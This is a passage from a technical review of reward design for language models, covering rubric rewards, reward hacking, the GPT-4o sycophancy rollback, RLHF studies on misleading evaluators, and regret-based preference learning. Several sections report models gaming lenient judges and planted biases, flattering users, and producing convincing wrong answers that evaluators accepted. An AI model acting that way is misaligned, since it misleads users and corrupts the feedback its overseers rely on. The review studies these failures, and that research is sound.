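GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models, so its mistakes could have raised both the reward and the test score. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria but did not apply them to these responses. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent check because its questions are multiple-choice, and the gain there was much smaller.

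### What separate criteria add

Separate criteria can make a judge more accurate. For about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, Gunjal and colleagues paired an answer that medical practitioners had approved with a version altered to make it worse. Judges of every size identified the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also leads to better training. They used instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as including a keyword or staying within a length limit, but did not use the program to compute the reward. DeepSeek-R1 turned each of about 56,000 prompts into a checklist, and a GPT-OSS model with 20 or 120 billion parameters judged each item. The reward was the share of items met. Rule-based checks on IFEval then gave an independent measure of quality without human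 raters.

Dash and colleagues describe a user who asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors and reasons, and wants the response to end with "Happy reading!" A five-item checklist gives 1.0 to a response that meets every item, 0.8 to one that leaves out the authors, and 0 to one that only says it prefers science fiction. An all-or-nothing reward would give the last two responses the same score, so the policy could not learn that the one without authors is closer to what the user wanted.

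Checklists can also reduce noise. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 0.25. The average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 0.25/K, or 0.05 for five items. The reduction is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on several items.

Partial credit also introduces an error of its own, because the response without authors earns 0.8 even though it doesn't fulfil the request. Dash and colleagues derive a condition under which a checklist still gives a more accurate update than a single verdict on an incomplete response:

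(e + d × m)² + 1/(4K) ≤ E

Here m is the share of items the response meets, and e is the probability that the judge approves an item the response fails. The judge approves an item the response meets with probability e + d, where d > 0. E is the probability that a judge grading the whole response approves it when it is incomplete. The condition assumes that verdicts are independent.

For the 20-billion-parameter judge, Dash and colleagues measured e = 0.283, d = 0.590 and E = 0.338. With five items, the left side of the condition is 0.32 for a response that meets two of them and 0.46 for one that meets three. The condition therefore guarantees an improvement only for responses that meet two items or fewer, and partial credit is riskiest for responses that are nearly complete.

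In training, checklists did better than verdicts on whole responses only with the weaker judge. The policy, Command R7B, started at 73.9 per cent on IFEval. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, it reached 84.2 per cent using checklists and 80.8 using whole-response verdicts. With the 120-billion-parameter judge, it reached 85.0 using checklists and 85.6 using whole-response verdicts. Training directly on the rule-based checks gave 88.9.

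The quality of the checklist also mattered. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the policy scored 75.1 with checklists written by its own starting version, 82.4 with DeepSeek-R1's and 85.9 with the true requirements. When the starting policy judged responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score did not improve. These prompts suit checklists because they state their requirements explicitly. A letter of condolence, for example, would be much harder to break down into separate items.

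### When the judge credits too much

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two ways rubric training can fail. In verifier failure, the training judge counts a criterion as met when stronger judges do not. The other problem is a limited rubric, which leaves out something important, so a poor response can score well even when judged accurately.

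The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses against the same rubrics but did not affect training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both domains.

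Medical and science experts provided about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain to check these judges against. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the experts by macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored from 79.4 to 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only 4 to 6 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B.

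This modest difference led to very different training runs. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off, whereas the two rose together with GPT-OSS-120B.

Mahmoud and colleagues measure the problem with an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they calculate what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent without an upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, showed about the same increase as the smaller policy.

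The rate could also rise without any new exploitation. An unreliable judge changes some verdicts at random between checkpoints, and these changes make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned using the physicians' criteria, are stronger evidence that the policy itself got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9 and stayed close to that level.

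Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common, illustrated here with the warfarin question:

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. For example, it might name the bleeding risk but leave out the warning signs that the criterion also requires.
- In 34.6 per cent, the judge credited something that the response did not state. It might infer an explanation of how the drugs interact from a statement that they do.
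- In 29.4 per cent, the judge accepted a related statement in place of the required one, such as a general remark about side effects instead of a warning about bleeding.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might prevent some of them.

Because the panel is expensive to run, the researchers also developed a way to detect the problem from the policy's probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled responses and measured the probability the policy assigned to them with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. Developers could use it to decide when to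 stop training.

The same test shows how much a rubric score depends on knowing what is in the rubric. On medical questions, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. After training with GPT-4o-mini, its score without the rubric never exceeded 0.38.

In ordinary training, researchers do not know all of a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a testbed that adds a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and another adds a bonus if the response shows a particular habit. The four habits were using certain words, adding a blessing, praising the response itself and following a fixed layout. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

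The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at step 116 for certain words, step 301 for the layout and step 478 for self-praise. Habits that appeared more often in good responses early in training tended to take hold sooner, although six runs are too few to establish a general rule. A likely reason is that updates that reinforced the good responses also reinforced the habits in them.

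Training with the self-praise bonus also lowered benchmark scores. On an instruction-following test, the starting model scored 31.7, and it scored 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the bonus. The corresponding HealthBench scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Five of the researchers took part in a blinded check of when the habits became visible, but response quality was measured automatically. The bonus was also large and consistent, so a model could be slower to exploit a real judge's weaker biases.

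### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge cannot correct for qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models compared its responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

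The panel's ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

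The panel's instructions probably explain some of the drop in quality. The judges had to base the factual score on the number of false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Longer responses contain more claims, so they can contain more errors even if the share of false claims stays the same. In a further analysis, responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was not higher (−0.01). The lower factual scores may therefore be due mainly to length. The experts had checked how well the panel judged individual criteria, but not whether its overall preferences matched those of patients or doctors.

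A better training judge still reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found a similar problem in creative writing. They trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving over 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, as can happen when character development improves while the plot gets worse.

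Adding more criteria does not fully solve this, because a weighted sum treats their effects as independent. In the warfarin example, the warning about bleeding adds the same amount to the reward whether or not the response also gives dangerous advice. A judge that gives an overall rating can account for such interactions, but its reasons are harder to check.

### Varying the criteria during training

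*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step. It ignores the same criteria for all responses to the same prompt in that step, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge still grades against the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

Suppose one response is ahead of its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another is ahead by 0.25 points on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being ignored, both responses have an average advantage of 0.5 before GRPO rescales it, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and only 0.0625 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a less consistent signal than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their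 results.

Independent dropout works less well when several criteria reward almost the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear organisation, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so it removes the reward for clear organisation about half the time.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their responses to benchmark prompts outside the training data. The table shows its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

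| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 30 per cent | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50 per cent | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 30 per cent | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50 per cent | 69.8 | 57.4 |

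Dropout reduced the later decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score 10 points higher than the late average with 50 per cent dropout. But finding that peak requires an independent judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Block Dropout improved the results further at every model size. Dropping 60 per cent of criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the rest no longer covered enough aspects of quality. Giving more weight to criteria on which responses differed most also did worse, with a late average of 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard.

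No human raters took part, and each setting had only one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded responses against rubrics, so its scores could miss qualities that the rubrics omitted. When Motwani and colleagues tested random dropping on creative writing, it raised the model's win rate against the starting model from 57.5 to 65.7 per cent on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1 to 55.4 per cent on another.

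### Models that judge their own responses

Dash and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own judge, which avoids running a second model during training. The policy could then raise its reward by writing better responses or by becoming a more lenient judge. In the mystery books example, wrongly accepting the response without authors would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1.0. Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent over 400 steps, which Dash and colleagues attribute to the judge approving almost everything.

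To prevent this, they trained the policy to judge labelled examples correctly, including some of its own recent responses. To label these responses, they had the policy judge each item several times and used its most consistent verdicts. They also penalized the policy for approving items in responses that had not passed the whole checklist.

With these changes, the best run scored 77.0 per cent after 100 steps, a modest gain over the starting score that required examples with known labels. The earlier decline happened over 400 steps, so the shorter runs do not show whether the safeguards would work over longer training.

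Motwani and colleagues avoid this kind of inflation in two ways. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so training cannot make it more lenient. The judge also compares responses in pairs and must pick a winner each time, so it cannot approve every response. For each criterion, a response's reward is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats.

The method also adds criteria gradually, usually one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with three criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This gives the policy a new goal at about the point where further training on a single criterion began to make stories worse.

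On FictionBench, a creative-writing benchmark with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won 73.9 per cent of comparisons with its starting version. Training with pairwise judging alone gave a win rate of 69.6 per cent, while introducing criteria gradually without pairwise judging gave 55.7 per cent. Most of the improvement in creative writing therefore seems to come from pairwise judging.

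The opposite was true on HealthBench. The full method raised the score by 14.6 per cent, and gradual introduction without pairwise judging raised it by 13.4 per cent. Ordinary rubric training raised it by 8.3 per cent, or 13.5 per cent with separate rubrics for each prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to judge on their own, so comparisons add less. However, they drew their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's grading rubrics, so HealthBench is a less independent test.

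Human ratings provide more direct evidence for creative writing. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of responses from the trained and starting models, and preferred the trained model's response 70.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, rather than the annotators, judged the new method against ordinary rubric training, and chose the new method's response in 71.4 per cent of comparisons.

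## User approval as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on a reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Better reward models reduced over-optimisation in Gao's experiment, but even a perfect model of users' approval will reward flattery if users approve of it.

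### Release and rollback

OpenAI explained the update briefly on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

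The withdrawn version praised people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

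Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a frank reply originally earns 0.4 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.15. The frank reply still earns more after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering reply earns 0.05 more, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI suspected something similar, but presented this as an early assessment. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first explanation, OpenAI was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not report a training run without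 the thumbs ratings in either account, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

The results of the tests before release are better established. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This test was very unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured much the same approval that OpenAI had added to the training reward.

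Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-launch evaluation for it, and had not asked the testers to look for it. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

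OpenAI then announced changes to its release process. It said behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, could now block a launch even if A/B results were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It would add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks and might let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of the rollback, too soon to know whether they would work.

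### When evaluators cannot tell that an answer is wrong

The April update changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of rewarding approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, more controlled experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It used tasks with known answers to compare what people approved of with what was correct.

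In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The 35 evaluators for the first task were experienced readers, such as teachers and editors, and the 10 for the second were students who knew Python. Each group judged responses to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had been through reinforcement learning.

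Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This was meant to resemble how the evaluators tested code, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

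| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (per cent) | Wrong answers accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. With one of the reward models, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than they had before training. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

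For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than when the reward imitated human judgement. This suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the original paper's question-answering experiment. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86 to 88 per cent of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In reruns with this code, the policy learned to give the same answer letter almost every time and argue for it.

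They then repeated one of the two question-answering setups, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, used a newer Llama model and added written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline was therefore not due to the missing text alone.

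Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many developers cut long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. That fairly describes some human feedback, but the original paper did not mention this design choice. Its results are better evidence about feedback from people who cannot check an answer than about ordinary training. The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations.

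They accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people, and say this has happened in released products. They distinguish feedback from users, as in the GPT-4o update, from feedback from paid annotators, who have instructions and no personal stake in the answer.

### Whether people rate agreeable answers higher

Personal advice is a harder case because there is usually no correct answer for a rater to check against. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a hypothetical dispute and an AI response that either sided with the user or, like most human readers, judged the user to be in the wrong. In the other, participants chatted with a model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives, and the model was instructed to be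 sycophantic or not.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28 per cent lower in the hypothetical disputes and 10 per cent lower in the real ones, though the experiments measured stated intentions and did not track what people later did. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that a single conversation with a sycophantic model can reduce people's willingness to repair a relationship.

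People may also choose flattery when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up would not show whether a user approved of a response because they felt understood or because the advice was useful.

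The preference has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no extra instructions. They first challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9 per cent correct answers, the one without extra instructions with 59.6 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7 per cent.

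Another 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. A reward based on ratings like these would penalise a blunt model but would not necessarily favour more flattery. The instructions also changed the model's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so it is unclear what the participants disliked.

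### How training enlarges a small bias

A slight preference for agreement among raters can become a strong habit in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens, using the penalised objective from the start of the derivation of DPO. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with it and those that do not. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, the best policy under the penalised objective agrees more often by

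p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/α) over the starting policy's agreeing responses, m_correct is the same average over its other responses, and Z is the average over all its responses. Agreement increases whenever m_agree exceeds m_correct.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing response over a correction 60 per cent of the time. As in the earlier example, a reward model that fits them perfectly scores agreement about 0.41 higher than correction. If the starting policy agrees 30 per cent of the time, training with α = 1 raises this to 39 per cent. With α = 0.5 it rises to 49 per cent, and with α = 0.1 to 96 per cent, even though raters preferred the correction 40 per cent of the time.

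A policy that rarely agrees with false claims is safer if the penalty is strong. If it initially agrees 1 per cent of the time, that rate rises to about 2 per cent with α = 0.5, but to 37 per cent with α = 0.1.

Training can make a type of response more common even when its average reward is lower than the alternative's. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5 per cent, perhaps the most charming ones, score 4. Corrections have the higher average, and training with α = 2 makes them more common. With α = 1, the few high-scoring responses are enough to make agreement more common instead.

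Shapira and colleagues found in experiments with several models and datasets that such reward gaps were common and predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. Their analysis covers only agreement with false beliefs, but the problems with GPT-4o were broader. For example, a model can encourage an angry user to act on impulse without saying anything false.

### Correcting the feedback

Feedback from people doesn't have to reward the wrong thing. Developers can give raters more information, for example, and the rerun by Chandna and colleagues supports this approach. With the newer model, supplying the full passage raised accuracy from near chance to 72 per cent, even though the reward model had learned from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users and not from correct answers. But the policy also received the full passage, so the gain was not due to better feedback alone.

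Expert raters might notice what users miss. The GPT-4o testers are an encouraging example, but a weak one, because their doubts were vague and OpenAI had given them no particular reason to look for sycophancy. The Python programmers in Wen's experiment were still misled, despite their expertise, when they had only ten minutes.

If developers know the direction of a bias, they can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. In the example with divided raters, subtracting 0.41 from the reward of every agreeing response would keep agreement at its starting level of 30 per cent, but would not lower it. Developers also need a way to recognise a false belief, which is easier for a wrong date than for one person's side of a quarrel.

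Another option is to ask for feedback after the outcome is known. A user who is told they were right to shout at a colleague may give the reply a thumbs-up that evening and regret following it a week later. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not say how it would measure it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were keener to return to the sycophantic model, so counting return visits would reward the same behaviour as counting thumbs-ups. Asking whether the quarrel was resolved would be a better test of the advice, but the answer comes late and depends on much besides the advice.

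Naveed and Fain measured an outcome directly in a second experiment. Another 198 people drafted emails, received feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. A language model graded the drafts but was not told which version had given the feedback. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between the versions. A reward based on the finished email would therefore have neither penalised the accuracy-first version, as satisfaction ratings might, nor favoured it. The emails were short complaints about a wrong delivery and a noisy neighbour, and the versions might differ in how much they help with work that depends more on good criticism.

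## Learning a policy directly from regret-based preferences

A person comparing two stretches of behaviour, called segments, could judge them in two ways. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the segment that collected more reward. Under the regret model, they prefer the one whose decisions lost less compared with optimal behaviour. Most algorithms assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what such algorithms learn if people judge by regret. Two later methods use the regret model to train a policy without learning a reward.

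### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each one equally often. Each step away wastes 2 points, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it, so the second segment has a regret of 4. The regret model therefore gives the first segment a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

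Both models have the same mathematical form:

P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(sum of g over segment 1 − sum of g over segment 2)

g is the reward for each step in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. Training adjusts g until the formula fits the recorded choices, regardless of what the designer believes g to be. So if people judge by regret, the trained model estimates the optimal advantage, even if the designer calls it a reward model.

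Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward, in place of the true reward, does not change which policies are optimal. The best action in each state earns 0 and worse actions earn less, so a policy earns the highest possible total by always taking the best action.

The advantage is also easier to learn from. The robot loses 1 point under the true reward whichever way it steps, so it must reach the goal before it can tell which direction is better. The advantage gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the robot can tell after one step. In Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an advantage estimated from 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward. This may explain why algorithms that assume partial return often work well.

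However, one kind of error in an estimated advantage can ruin the policy. When the segments in each pair are equally long, adding a constant to the value of every step does not change the predicted preferences. Suppose the learned values are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Stepping away and back then earns 1 point each time, so the best policy under this reward is to walk back and forth forever. If the values are all too low, every step earns a negative reward, so a policy may end a task that it should have continued.

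Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. They compared policies that maximised the total learned value with policies that took the highest-valued action in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these they could predict which policy would do better from whether the task should end and whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total.

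One remedy is to extend segments that end early with extra steps in a final state where nothing happens and the reward is always 0. Comparisons with these segments give the learned values a common zero point. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest value in each state much closer to 0 and improved the policies trained on the total of the learned values, though some error remained. A designer could also subtract each state's highest value from all the values in that state. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change which policy is best if people had judged by partial return.

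If the designer is confident that people judge by regret, it is simpler to skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest learned advantage, since adding a constant to every action's advantage does not change which action has the highest. Knox and colleagues generated all the preferences in these experiments from the regret model, so the results show what happens if people judge by regret but are not evidence that they do.

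### What this means for chat models

Developers usually train a chat model to maximise the learned score of each response on its own, even though a conversation can have many turns. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor, γ, to 0. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at 0 later turns are ignored. Reward is normally added up over the whole task, and Knox and colleagues point out that developers have not justified departing from this.

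Suppose a user asks how much tax they owe but does not name a country. One response guesses the country and gives a figure, and another asks where the user lives. The training code is the same whether the score is a reward for the current turn or an optimal advantage. Maximising a reward for the current turn may be short-sighted, since asking where the user lives only becomes useful a turn later. An optimal advantage already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is right for any value of γ.

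This reinterpretation assumes that raters think ahead. It also makes no difference when the conversation ends after one response, because both responses start from the same prompt and the regret and partial-return models therefore predict the same choices. Knox and colleagues did not train a language model, and they leave open how a model should search for the best response, for example by generating it one token at a time.

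The distinction would matter more if developers added up the learned scores over several turns. If the scores were really advantages, a constant error could encourage the model to prolong conversations or cut them short, just as it affected the robot. Learning a true reward from regret-based preferences would avoid this, but the known method has to recalculate the optimal advantage each time training changes the reward. That would be difficult for a task as complex as conversation.

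### Deriving contrastive preference learning

Finding the action with the highest advantage is easy when there are only four directions to compare, but much harder for a robot arm with a continuous range of movements or a language model with a huge number of possible responses. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this search by learning the policy directly.

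Contrastive preference learning (CPL) starts from a form of reinforcement learning that encourages some randomness by adding a bonus of −α log π(a | s) to the reward for each action. The bonus is larger for actions the policy was less likely to take. On average, it equals α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. With a finite number of actions, the bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a reference policy that makes all actions equally likely.

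An asterisk marks values under the best policy, π*. In each state, this policy maximises the average of Q*(s, a) − α log π(a | s). The solution has the same form as the reweighting formula in the derivation of DPO:

π*(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a) / α) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over all actions. Substituting the solution back into the average gives V*(s) = α log Z(s). Taking the logarithm of the formula and multiplying by α then gives the identity that CPL relies on:

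α log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

In the earlier algebra example, factorising had a value of 0.8 and guessing at a substitution had a value of 0.3. With α = 0.5, the best policy factorises 73 per cent of the time. The state value is 0.96, so the advantages are −0.16 and −0.66. Each advantage equals α times the logarithm of that action's probability. The better action's advantage is no longer zero because the state value now includes the bonus for randomness, but the two advantages still differ by 0.5.

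CPL replaces the optimal advantage in the regret model with α log π, where π is the policy being trained:

P(segment 1 preferred) = logistic(S₁ − S₂), where S = α × sum of γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)

The sum runs over the steps t of each segment. Training minimises −log P for the recorded choices, as when fitting a reward model. It needs no reward or value model, and the policy need not generate new behaviour. The policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so training cannot add an arbitrary constant to the advantages. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best policy given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model.

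DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action, both actions start from the same state, and the task then ends. Q* then equals the reward, and V* is the same for both actions, so it cancels. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty changes log π to log(π / π_ref), which gives the DPO formula.

Using the KL penalty with longer segments gives a multi-step version of DPO, which could compare two conversations over several turns. Hejna and colleagues knew of no multi-step preference dataset for language models when they wrote the paper. Splitting a single response into tokens would not change DPO if γ = 1, because the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response.

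### Actions that nobody compared

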